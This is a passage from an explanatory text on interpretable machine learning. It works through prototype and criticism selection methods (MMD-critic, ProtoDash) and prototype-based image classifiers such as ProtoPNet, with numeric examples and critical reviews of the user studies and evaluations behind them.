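A generated image can reveal that a classifier responds to something no available photograph contains. For the horse classifier, a search might produce an image of a copyright tag without a horse, even if every tagged photograph in the collection also showed a horse.

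A real photograph shows that the model responds in a certain way to something that actually occurs. A group of photographs also gives some idea of how much the inputs that excite the model vary and how often a feature appears in them. If 30 of the 50 highest-scoring horse pictures had a tag, a viewer would have reason to investigate it. The same count among 50 generated images would mean little, because the number of different pictures a search produces depends on its starting points and settings.

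It therefore seems sensible to use both generated and real images, as Geirhos and colleagues recommend, and to treat the generated ones as a source of hypotheses instead of as confirmation. Showing people both kinds is not enough, since those who saw a mixture in the covered-square experiment did no better than those who saw one kind. Somebody still has to change the suspected feature in real photographs and measure the model's response. When the original photographs are private, as medical images often are, outsiders may have only generated images, and the hospital that holds the originals may have to run this test.

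## Prototypes and criticisms selected from real data

The photographs that most excite a model are only one kind of example that researchers can pick from a data set. Poché and colleagues distinguish several others. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan of $5,000:

| Kind of example | Question it answers | For the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Similar example | Which known case is most like this one? | A refused application for $5,100 |
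| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would alter the decision? | A similar application for $4,500, which the model approves |
| Semi-factual | How much could change without altering the decision? | A similar application for $4,600, which the model still refuses |
| Influential training example | Which training case, if removed, would most change the model's answer? | An earlier loan that the borrower did not repay |
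| Prototype | What does a typical member of the class look like? | A typical refused application |

The first three explain a single decision, and a prototype describes a class. Influential examples can do either, but finding them exactly requires retraining the model without each training case in turn, so researchers usually estimate the effect of removing each one.

People sometimes combine counterfactual explanations with prototypes. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to explain a classifier's mistakes on handwritten digits and doodles by editing the pictures. Counterfactual algorithms often look for the smallest edit that changes the classifier's answer. The participants made larger edits, which brought the pictures closer to prototypes of the other class.

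### Covering a class with prototypes

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, wanted every training example to have a prototype of its own class nearby and none of another class nearby, with as few prototypes as possible. "Nearby" means within a fixed distance, the radius, so each prototype covers the examples inside a ball around it. The method looks for the set of prototypes with the lowest total cost:

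cost = uncovered examples + wrong coverings + λ × number of prototypes

A wrong covering occurs when an example falls inside the ball of another class's prototype. Bien and Tibshirani usually set λ to 1 divided by the number of training examples, so that the number of prototypes matters only when choosing between otherwise equal solutions.

Finding the cheapest set exactly can take too long on large data sets, so they prefer a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the prototype with the largest gain and stops when no gain is positive:

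gain = newly covered examples of its class − covered examples of other classes − λ

Suppose a class has members 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the radius is 1.5. With four examples, λ is 0.25. The search picks 2 first because it covers three members, for a gain of 3 − 0.25 = 2.75. It then picks 10, which covers only itself, for a gain of 0.75, and stops with two prototypes. If the data also contain a single member of another class at 11, λ is 0.2 and a ball around 10 would wrongly cover 11. Adding 10 would then give a gain of 1 − 1 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the search doesn't pick it. Without the example at 11, increasing the radius to 8.5 would let 2 cover the whole class alone.

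Bien and Tibshirani applied the method to 7,291 images of handwritten digits. The first 88 prototypes included many more zeros than ones, because people write zeros in more ways. Some of the sevens had a serif and others did not, but none looked much like a one.

The method doesn't always give a short summary. Tan, Hooker and Wells (2016), in *Tree Space Prototypes*, applied it to medical records, with 461 patients in the training set, and tuned the radius on separate data. The method selected all 461 patients as prototypes. Classifying new patients by the nearest prototype was 76 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent using six medoids.

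### Matching the whole data set

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex data set, and that people also need to see what the prototypes leave out. Their method, MMD-critic, selects both prototypes and criticisms.

It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two inputs. A common choice gives 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses the kernel to measure how far the prototypes are from matching the data:

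MMD² = average similarity within the data − 2 × average similarity between data and prototypes + average similarity within the prototypes

Each average within a set includes the similarity of every member to itself. The first term doesn't depend on the prototypes, so minimizing MMD² is the same as maximizing this score:

score = 2 × average similarity between data and prototypes − average similarity within the prototypes

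The first part of the score rewards prototypes that resemble many inputs, and the second penalizes prototypes that resemble one another.

For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, take the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2). Neighbours such as 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.61, while 1 and 3 have 0.14. The similarity of 10 to the others is practically zero. The average similarity of 2 to the data is (0.61 + 1 + 0.61 + 0)/4 = 0.553, so its score as the only prototype is 2 × 0.553 − 1 = 0.11. The other scores are:

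| Prototypes | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 1, or 3 | −0.13 |
| 10 | −0.50 |
| 2 and 10 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 2, or 2 and 3 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 10, or 3 and 10 | 0.19 |

MMD-critic also searches greedily, adding whichever input gives the highest score at each step. It chooses 2 first. If a second prototype is allowed, it adds 10, because 1 and 3 are too similar to 2 to raise the score much.

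To find criticisms, the method uses the witness function:

f(x) = average similarity of x to the data − average similarity of x to the prototypes

A large positive value means that the prototypes underrepresent the inputs around x, and a large negative value means that they overrepresent them. The criticisms are the inputs with the largest absolute values. An extra term in the search favours criticisms that differ from one another.

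With 2 as the only prototype, f(10) is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, while f(1) and f(3) are both 0.44 − 0.61 = −0.17, so 10 is the strongest criticism.

*Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* had earlier used the witness function to compare a statistical model with its training data and find where the model misrepresented the data most. In MMD-critic, the prototypes replace the statistical model. A criticism is therefore a data point that the prototypes represent poorly, not necessarily one that a classifier gets wrong.

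### What the greedy search guarantees

A theorem from 1978 guarantees that a greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible score. The theorem requires that adding an item never lowers the score (monotonicity) and that an item adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one (submodularity). No efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP, according to a talk by Gao (2017) on the MMD-critic paper.

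Jitkrittum (2017), in another talk on the paper, gives a condition under which Kim and colleagues derive both properties. With n inputs, the similarity between any two different inputs must be at most

k* / (n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3)

where k* is the similarity of an input to itself. For four inputs, the limit is 1/85. The similarity between 1 and 2 is about 50 times too large, although the greedy search still finds one of the two best pairs. For a thousand inputs, the limit is about one billionth. A kernel that meets it treats almost any two photographs as having nothing in common, which defeats the purpose of looking for representative ones.

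The condition also doesn't ensure monotonicity at the first step. An empty set scores 0 by definition, but if four inputs meet the condition, any single prototype scores below −0.48. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly hold for small sets of prototypes, and the greedy search is safer to treat as a rule of thumb that often works.

### The same number as prototype and outlier

In the example, 10 is the strongest criticism when only one prototype is allowed, but it becomes a prototype when two are allowed, even though the data are the same. The pair 1 and 3 scores exactly as well as 2 and 10, and with that pair 10 would again be the strongest criticism. The search finds 2 and 10 only because it had already selected 2.

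The kernel matters as much as the number of prototypes. A wider kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/50), gives 1 and 10 a similarity of 0.20 and makes 1, 2 and 3 nearly identical. The first prototype is now 3 and the second is 2. The strongest criticism is 1, whose witness value of −0.18 is larger in magnitude than the 0.14 for 10. The method picks 1 because the prototypes give too much weight to its neighbourhood, which is not what a viewer would expect a criticism to mean. Whether an input becomes a prototype or a criticism therefore depends on settings that somebody chose, and viewers should know those settings.

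*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) makes part of this sharp division a matter of degree by giving each prototype a weight of zero or more. It chooses the weights that bring the weighted prototypes closest to the data. With the original kernel, it selects 2 and then 10, as MMD-critic does, but gives them weights of 0.55 and 0.25. MMD-critic counts both equally, as if 10 represented half the data. The weights also break the tie, because 2 and 10 now match the data better than 1 and 3 do.

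Gurumoorthy and colleagues describe criticisms as the examples farthest from the prototypes or with the least weight. By this definition, 10 can be both a prototype and a criticism, and its low weight shows that it represents few cases. ProtoDash works with any symmetric positive definite kernel, including those used here, so it avoids the condition on similarities, but its guarantee is weaker and depends on how far the problem departs from submodularity. ProtoDash can also select examples from one data set to represent another.

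### Prototypes with their important features

None of these methods shows which features of a prototype matter. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) introduced a method designed to do so. It sorts unlabelled data into clusters and simultaneously learns a prototype and a set of important features for each cluster. In one of the paper's examples, the prototype for a cluster of cartoon faces is a green, square face. Colour and shape are the important features, while the eyes and mouth can vary.

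The model assumes that members of a cluster mostly share the prototype's important features. Suppose colour is important, there are three possible colours, and the prototype is green. With the settings used for the cartoon faces, green gets a weight of 51 and the other two colours get 1 each, so on average 51/53, or 96 percent, of the colour values drawn from that cluster are green. If colour is unimportant, all three colours get equal weight. One input can also combine features from several clusters, as a film fan's history might combine a typical horror fan's choices with a typical action fan's.

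In one experiment, 24 people each saw the ingredients of 16 recipes, without the names of the dishes, and assigned each recipe to one of four to six clusters. For half the recipes, they saw the ingredients of a prototype recipe for each cluster. For the other half, they saw an equally long list of each cluster's top ingredients, found by LDA, a standard method for finding topics in text.

Participants were right 85.9 percent of the time with prototypes and 71.3 percent with LDA, a statistically significant difference. They took about 32 seconds per question with both and reported no clear preference, so they apparently didn't notice how much better they did with prototypes. This is fairly good evidence that a whole, coherent case can be easier to use than a list of common features. The experiment didn't mark the important features, so it doesn't show whether marking them helps.

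### Whether criticisms help people

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo tested MMD-critic in a pilot study. Each question showed six related groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new photograph to assign to one of them. Guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time. The study compared four ways of presenting the groups:

| Images shown for each group | Correct | Minutes per question |
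|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Randomly chosen images | 55% | 1.31 |
| The full set of images | 56% | 1.86 |

The first three conditions used the same number of images. The study was very small. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's slides list three participants with 21 questions each. The paper, whose account Jitkrittum reproduces, mentions four participants and says that the first three questions were for practice. That leaves at most 72 scored answers, or 18 per condition if they were divided evenly, so the advantage of adding criticisms comes to about two answers.

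The study also couldn't show whether MMD-critic's choice of criticisms mattered. In the conference's published reviews of the paper (NIPS, 2016), one reviewer suggested that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked as well. Another objected that the paper compared MMD-critic only with methods for selecting prototypes, not with existing methods for finding outliers.

Stock and Cisse (2017) ran a larger comparison in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, with 1,600 valid answers from online workers. For each question, workers saw six images for each of six ImageNet classes and assigned a new photograph to one of the classes. The six images were either all prototypes or three prototypes and three criticisms.

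Besides MMD-critic, Stock and Cisse tested two methods based on a classifier's responses. In one, prototypes were images to which the classifier gave a high probability, and criticisms were images to which it gave a low probability. In the other, prototypes were images that the classifier still recognized after ten steps of an adversarial attack, and criticisms were images that it misclassified after one step.

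| Selection method | Six prototypes | Three prototypes and three criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| MMD-critic | 53.2% | 50.6% |
| Predicted probability | 52.4% | 49.4% |

Six random images gave 49.8 percent. In Stock and Cisse's figures, replacing three prototypes with criticisms raised the score only for the adversarial method and lowered it for the other two, including MMD-critic. This contradicts their statement that criticisms always helped.

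Even these differences may be due to chance. Stock and Cisse report a spread of about 3.2 points for each percentage, which matches the standard error expected from roughly 230 answers per condition. Including criticisms changed the percentages by only 2 to 3.1 points. The largest gap in the study, 7.7 points between the adversarial method and predicted probability when both included criticisms, is only about 1.7 times its standard error. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit from criticisms, but it does not support the large one suggested by the pilot. It also tested criticisms as replacements for prototypes, so it does not show whether adding them to a full set of six prototypes would help.

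*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) tested prototypes without criticisms as explanations of a program that had learned by trial and error to drive a simulated racing car. One group of 25 people saw a prototype scene for each of the program's actions, such as braking, and another group of 25 got no explanation. Both groups rated how likely the car was to drive safely in 20 situations. Ten came from the ordinary track, where the car drove safely, and ten from a modified track with new types of road and red obstacles, where it failed.

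The two groups gave similar ratings for the ordinary track. On the modified track, people who had seen prototypes recognized the danger better, while the others tended to overestimate the car's safety. Unlike in the animal studies, participants in this study had to predict a model's behaviour. But the prototypes may have helped mainly by showing what the ordinary track looked like, so that the obstacles seemed out of place. A third group shown randomly chosen scenes from that track would have helped test this.

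### Explaining the data or the model

The main objection to selected prototypes is that many of them don't depend on the model. Poché and colleagues note that researchers usually select prototypes without using it. For example, the two horse classifiers discussed earlier learned from the same photographs, but only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the copyright tag. A method that uses only the photographs and their labels would give both classifiers the same prototypes, so it couldn't reveal this difference.

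The animal studies share this weakness. They scored answers against the true group or class of the new photograph, regardless of what a classifier would have predicted, so a participant could get every answer right without knowing anything about any classifier's mistakes. This applies even to Stock and Cisse's adversarial method, which uses a classifier to choose the images.

Selecting prototypes from the data can still help someone who wants to know what a million photographs contain, rather than how a model works. One can also test a classifier on the selected prototypes and criticisms. If it fails on many of the criticisms, it may handle unusual cases badly. This test shows where the classifier fails but not which features it uses.

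A stronger reply is to measure similarity as the model does. Poché and colleagues trace one version of this to Rich Caruana and co-authors, who proposed comparing inputs by the distance between their vectors in a network's last hidden layer. MMD-critic can use the same vectors in its kernel. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo did something similar when they selected dog photographs using vectors from an existing image network, and they list kernels that depend on the model as future work.

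Suppose that, in the number example, a network treats every number above 3 as if it were 3. Its latent values for 1, 2, 3 and 10 are then 1, 2, 3 and 3, so 10 is an ordinary case for the network even though it is an outlier in the data. With the original kernel, the first prototype is still 2, but the witness value of 10 falls from 0.25 to 0.08, and 1 becomes the strongest criticism with a value of −0.14.

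Latent distance, like the latent-space medoids described earlier, leaves out the model's final weights. Another approach compares heatmaps, counting two inputs as similar if the same features seem to have influenced the model's decisions on them. Any faults in the heatmaps then affect this measure of similarity.

For a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, Tan and colleagues derived the similarity measure from the trees. Each tree sorts an input through a series of tests to an endpoint called a leaf. If two inputs reach the same leaf in 80 of 100 trees, their similarity is 0.8. Features that the trees rarely use have little effect on this similarity. The prototypes therefore depend on the forest, but Tan and colleagues judged them by how well they predicted the true classes. On a data set about types of glass, their method reached at most 47 percent accuracy,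 compared with 56 percent for ordinary medoids. This accuracy doesn't show whether the prototypes describe the forest well, since a faithful description of a model should reproduce its errors too.

Later work on tabular data directly tests whether prototypes agree with the model. *This part looks alike this* (2025) defines a prototype as a real case paired with the class the model assigned to it, whether or not that class is correct. *Alike Parts* (2026) adds information about which features influence the model's predictions. It measures fidelity, which is how often classifying an input by its nearest prototype gives the same class as the model. The added information tended to improve fidelity, but the improvement was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p ≈ 0.068).

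Stock and Cisse's adversarial method, which depends more directly on the classifier's decisions than latent distance does, led them to suspect that the classifier had come to associate basketball with Black players. ImageNet's training photographs of basketball were fairly balanced, with about 53 percent showing at least one Black person and 55 percent at least one white person. The figures were 78 and 44 percent among the prototypes they inspected, and about 20 and 90 percent among the criticisms.

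They then collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet that differed most obviously in the skin colour of the people. The classifier labelled all the photographs of Black people "basketball" and gave the others different labels. The photographs in each pair also differ in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than editing a single photograph, as researchers did with the copyright tag. But the pairs test the classifier's outputs, which a prototype selected from the data alone cannot do.

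## Classifiers that decide by comparison with prototypes

A prototype selected from a data set may not resemble anything the model uses. To avoid this problem, researchers have designed classifiers that decide by comparing inputs with prototypes. The best-known is ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). It uses part-prototypes, learned vectors that each stand for a piece of an image, such as a bird's head. An earlier network by some of the same researchers compared whole images and used a second network to turn its prototypes into pictures, but the pictures were unrealistic when the training data were natural photographs.

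### From a grid of vectors to a class score

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, after cropping each photograph to the bird. The first part of the network is an ordinary convolutional network that turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of latent vectors, so each photograph has 49 vectors instead of one. Each vector corresponds roughly to a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the photograph.

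Every species has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 in total. A prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the grid. The network calculates the squared distance d² between the prototype and each of the 49 vectors, and converts it into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the two vectors are identical. If ε is 0.0001, identical vectors score 9.2, vectors with a squared distance of 1 score 0.69, and the score approaches zero as the distance grows. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. It then computes a weighted sum of these highest scores for each class and applies softmax to the sums to get probabilities.

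Suppose a very small version of the network has three prototypes and has to tell sparrows from finches. For a new photograph, it might compute these values:

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity | Weight for "sparrow" | Weight for "finch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow's bill | 0.05 | 3.04 | 1 | 0 |
| Sparrow's breast | 0.20 | 1.79 | 1 | 0 |
| Finch's bill | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |

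The sparrow score is 3.04 + 1.79 = 4.83 and the finch score is 0.98, so the probability of "sparrow" is 98 percent. (The real network gives every class the same number of prototypes, so no class starts with an advantage.) The explanation consists of the prototypes, the parts of the photograph that match them best, and the scores. In one published example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.5 against a prototype of that species and its wing scores 4.4 against another.

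### Three stages of training

In the first stage, a program adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The final weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. The program minimizes

classification loss + λ₁ × distance to own class − λ₂ × distance to other classes

Training uses two distances, each squared and averaged over the training photographs. The first is from a photograph's closest patch to the nearest prototype of its own species, and the second is to the nearest prototype of any other species. Training reduces the first and increases the second, which moves patches towards prototypes of their own species and away from the others.

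The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from the grids of its class's training photographs. Each prototype then equals the network's representation of one patch of a real photograph, which people can look at. Projection could change the network's answers, but Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it won't change a correct answer if the prototypes move only a little and the top class leads by a wide enough margin.

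The third stage adjusts only the final weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero. With weights of −0.5, the finch score in the example would have been 0.98 − 0.5 × 4.83 = −1.44, partly because the bird looked like a sparrow. Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on such reasoning by elimination.

ProtoPNet was about as accurate as the same networks without prototypes:

| Underlying network | With prototypes | Without prototypes |
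|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Adding up the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 percent, but a reader would then have three times as many prototypes to inspect.

### ProtoTree, ProtoPool and PIP-Net

ProtoTree, a later design, arranges the network's prototypes in a decision tree. At each branch, the network checks whether one prototype is present in the photograph and goes left or right accordingly, until it reaches a class. This gives a short path to follow, but most of the prototypes along it may be absent from the photograph. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bird classified as a sparrow because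 it has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, though many other species also lack these features.

Rymarczyk and colleagues' own design, ProtoPool, lets classes share prototypes because different classes can have features in common. Many bird species have yellow feathers, for example. Each class has up to ten slots, and training gradually assigns one prototype from a common pool to each slot. With ResNet-34 as the underlying network, ProtoPool classified 80.3 percent of the birds correctly using 202 prototypes, compared with 79.5 percent for a ProtoPNet with 1,655.

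To discourage prototypes of the background, ProtoPool also changes the score to the highest similarity in the grid minus the average similarity. In one of its examples, a striped wing has a maximum of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, which gives a score of 5.58. If a prototype matched plain sky and the photograph were full of sky, the average would be almost as high as the maximum and the score would be close to zero.

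PIP-Net treats each channel of its convolutional network as a prototype, rather than using separate prototype vectors. A softmax at every grid position encourages each patch to belong to only one prototype. During training, the network receives two altered versions of the same picture and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype. The weights in its final layer are all positive or zero, and it can abstain if no prototype matches well. People learn what a prototype stands for by looking at patches that activate its channel, which has the same difficulties as interpreting channels in any other network.

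### An explanation that is also the computation

Chen and colleagues contrast ProtoPNet with post-hoc methods such as activation maximization, writing that its explanations "are actually used during classification and are not created posthoc". In the sparrow example, the network got its answer by adding up the scores in the table, so the scores are not an estimate of why it answered "sparrow". Rudin, one of the paper's authors, recommends this kind of model instead of black boxes that are explained afterwards.

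The claim is true of everything the network does after computing the distances. It does not cover the convolutional layers that turn pixels into the 49 vectors, which are as hard to interpret as any other classifier's. When the network computes a distance of 0.05 between two vectors, the explanation shows this as two pictures of bills that look alike. A viewer who accepts this assumes that the vectors are close because the patches look alike to people.

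Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this assumption in both directions. They first checked whether patches that ProtoPNet scores as similar always look alike to people. They trained three ProtoPNets on the bird photographs and chose test photographs in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. They then searched for faint noise, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, that would lower the similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach better than it had matched the head. The networks still named the right species, so a user could not have told from their answers that the explanation no longer made sense.

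The other experiment tested whether patches that look alike to people are necessarily similar for the network. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged. After training on this mixture, the networks found close matches in compressed test photographs of the first group. On the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same to people, the similarity scores dropped sharply. The networks had evidently learned to use traces of compression to identify the species, although the explanations showed parts of birds.

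Relying on traces of compression resembles the horse classifier's reliance on a copyright tag, but it is harder to notice. A ProtoPNet that relied on the tag might have displayed a patch containing it. Traces of compression are spread through the whole picture, so every patch the network displays contains them, and a viewer cannot tell from the patches how important they are.

Both experiments deliberately created the conditions for failure, and their results are mainly examples, so they do not show how often explanations go wrong in ordinary use. The compression experiment is more worrying because real collections often combine pictures from different sources, such as hospitals with different scanners. Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They found that training on altered images made the networks more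 robust but less accurate.

### Whether people agree with the matches

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports the first studies of how people understand ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with 50 online participants in each study. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers left out species names so that participants would have to rely on the explanation. For ProtoPNet, participants believed 73.2 percent of the correct predictions and 53.6 percent of the wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0 and 62.8 percent.

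Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions even when the predictions are wrong. The evidence is stronger for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet. Participants varied so much that ProtoPNet's 53.6 percent is not clearly different from guessing, while ProtoTree's 62.8 percent is. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much of the trust the explanations caused. It does show that people could not rely on the explanations to catch errors.

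In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible answers and had to choose the correct one. They were right 54.5 percent of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8 percent with ProtoTree, and 71.2 percent with heatmaps from GradCAM, a widely used post-hoc method. Guessing would give 25 percent. These figures cover only photographs that the models had classified correctly. The ProtoTree used in the study had 511 branching points, which was too much for participants in a trial run, so the researchers showed participants in the study the earlier steps and asked them to decide only the last two. Participants answered 86.5 percent of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so the tree format was probably not the problem.

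Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the patch it matched. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, and neither was statistically significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12). For correlations of this size, those p-values correspond to about ten data points, so this part of the study was too small to support much of a conclusion about ProtoPNet.

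Even so, participants said they valued explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting, or 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk one. ProtoPNet lost at most 3.5 points of accuracy in its original tests, so many users might accept it. But participants rated their own understanding lower after they learned their scores.

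In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticise HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale and for hiding the scores that the models use. They asked online workers to compare pairs instead. They tested six part-prototype models, and a method that extracts concepts without classifying, on birds, cars and a selection of cats, dogs and their relatives.

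Their experiments separate three things that a user needs to understand:

| What people judged | Size of the experiment | ProtoPNet | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which prototype is easier to interpret | 1,104 pairs | Chosen 51.7% of the time | TesNet, 73.3% |
| Whether a prototype is acceptable at all | 1,304 pairs | 65.5% | TesNet, 95.2% |
| Which prototype is more like the patch it matched | 1,156 pairs | Chosen 64.5% of the time | TesNet, 71.9% |
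| Whether a prototype and its match are alike at all | 1,984 pairs | 40.4% | TesNet, 43.0% |
| Which class the model chose | 607 explanations | 96.0% correct | ProtoPNet, 96.0% |

TesNet is a variant of ProtoPNet that encourages the prototypes of a class to differ from one another. People found nearly all its prototypes understandable, but accepted fewer than half of the matches it made between prototypes and image patches. For example, a prototype can clearly show a bird's wing while the patch matched with it looks like something else.

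The high score in the last row should be read with caution. Participants saw the ten strongest prototypes, each with a class number and a relative score, so they could find the answer by checking which class had the most support. This tests whether people can follow the final sum, which was not in doubt. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. Only 12 percent of ProtoPool's decisions on the birds met this condition, and even on those photographs, people guessed the class correctly only 48.8 percent of the time. Sharing prototypes between classes shortens the list but makes the sum harder to follow, because one prototype can support more than one class.

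### Whether the highlighted patch is the right one

ProtoPNet can also mark the wrong part of a photograph as the match. It enlarges its 7-by-7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5 percent of the values. If these values lie in two separate places, the rectangle also includes whatever is between them. Davoodi and colleagues show a prototype whose strongest responses are in the background, although its rectangle includes part of the animal. They outlined the strong responses instead of drawing a rectangle.

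A more accurate outline does not solve the whole problem, because each vector in the grid can depend on pixels outside its own square. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions, so after many layers a single vector can contain information from a large part of the photograph. Mikołaj Sacha and co-authors proposed testing the highlighted region by altering the rest of the picture. If the region contains what the prototype responds to, the similarity should hardly change and the highlight should stay in place.

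The change in similarity is measured as a percentage, so a fall from 4 to 3 is a change of 25 percent. The change in location is the fraction of the total area covered by the old and new highlighted squares that they don't share. If a square of 20 by 20 pixels moves 10 pixels to the side, the two squares share 200 of the 600 pixels they cover together, so the change is 1 − 200/600, or 67 percent.

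Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, applied these measures and several new ones to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. They replaced simple enlargement with a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation, but the results were still mixed. The highlights fitted PIP-Net best, and ProtoPNet's prototypes depended on larger areas than the highlights showed.

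### Purity, consistency and stability

Other measures test whether a prototype consistently matches the same part of an object. They require photographs in which people have marked the parts, such as a bird's bill and left wing.

**Purity** is the share of a prototype's image patches that overlap with the same marked part. If eight of a prototype's ten closest training patches show a bill and two show a twig, its purity is 0.8.

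*OPAL* (2026) describes **consistency** as a measure of whether a prototype repeatedly falls on the same part in test photographs of its class. **Stability** measures whether it still falls on that part after small changes to the photograph. A prototype that lands on a bird's bill in 45 of 50 photographs is fairly consistent, but it is not very stable if faint noise moves it to the wing in 20 of them.

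All three measures assess location. A prototype could land on the bill every time and still respond to its colour, its outline or traces of compression. A high score therefore supports the claim that the network compares bills, but doesn't show which features of the bills it compares. OPAL also warns against generalizing from these measures, since only one of its five data sets, the bird photographs, has the necessary labels.

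Schlinge and colleagues found that consistency was generally low for all three models they compared and only slightly better for PIP-Net. Most prototypes covered several parts of the bird across the test photographs, even if they seemed to show one clear thing in any single photograph. PIP-Net was also the least affected by changes in brightness, noise and compression, which fits how it is trained.

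| On the bird photographs | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.2% | 67.3% | 74.0% |
| Prototypes in use | 2,000 | 205 | 858 |
| Prototypes with a noticeable score in one photograph | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |

The third row counts prototypes that score at least a tenth as high as the strongest one. ProtoPNet has 1,348 of these, but 99.3 percent of its final weights are practically zero. That leaves about 14 weights per class, so most of the active prototypes have almost no effect on any particular class score.

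Schlinge and colleagues did not calculate purity, but they note that PIP-Net's consistency in their test was notably lower than its purity in the original study. Purity covered only the ten closest training patches, while consistency covers test photographs in general. The same problem arises when a channel is judged by the photographs that activate it most, which make its behavior look tidier than it is.

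The comparison may somewhat underrate the models. Their accuracy on birds and cars was 5 to 10 points below the originally published figures, and PIP-Net used a grid of 7 by 7 positions instead of its usual 28 by 28. A coarser grid makes it more likely that one position covers two parts of a bird. Schlinge and colleagues wanted to see whether the models stay interpretable in less than ideal conditions, and their results are better evidence about that than about how the designs rank at their best.

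Schlinge and colleagues also tested a remedy suggested by Chen and colleagues, deleting prototypes whose closest training patches come from many different classes, since these usually show the background. Deleting them hardly reduced how much background the remaining prototypes covered. Accuracy on the birds fell from 70.2 to 69.1 percent. Schlinge and colleagues take this as a sign that the deleted prototypes mattered, but the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

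### Showing more and separating colour from shape

To address these criticisms, some later models show several patches for each prototype. If all of them show a yellow breast but the background varies, the viewer can probably ignore the background. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) points out that the viewer still has to infer what the patches have in common. Looking at the same yellow breasts, one person could settle on the colour and another on the texture of the feathers.

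*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) changes hue or shape and measures the effect on the similarity score, which directly shows how much a match depends on each. However, this is a post-hoc explanation of a model that was supposed to be interpretable without one. *LucidPPN* (2024) builds part of the explanation into the model by separating colour from other features, showing how much of a match is due to colour. Elhadri and colleagues note that shape and texture remain mixed together.

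People can also correct the prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues describe a method in which users inspect the prototypes and remove those that rely on misleading features. They describe another that learns from people's preferences which prototypes to keep, replace or retrain. Both work only if each prototype has one clear meaning. If a prototype responds to both a crow's bill and the branch beneath it, removing it to get rid of the branch also removes the bill, so the user would need some way to split it in two. Users also can't remove a fault they can't see, so they would have kept every prototype in the compression experiment.

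### Keeping prototypes apart

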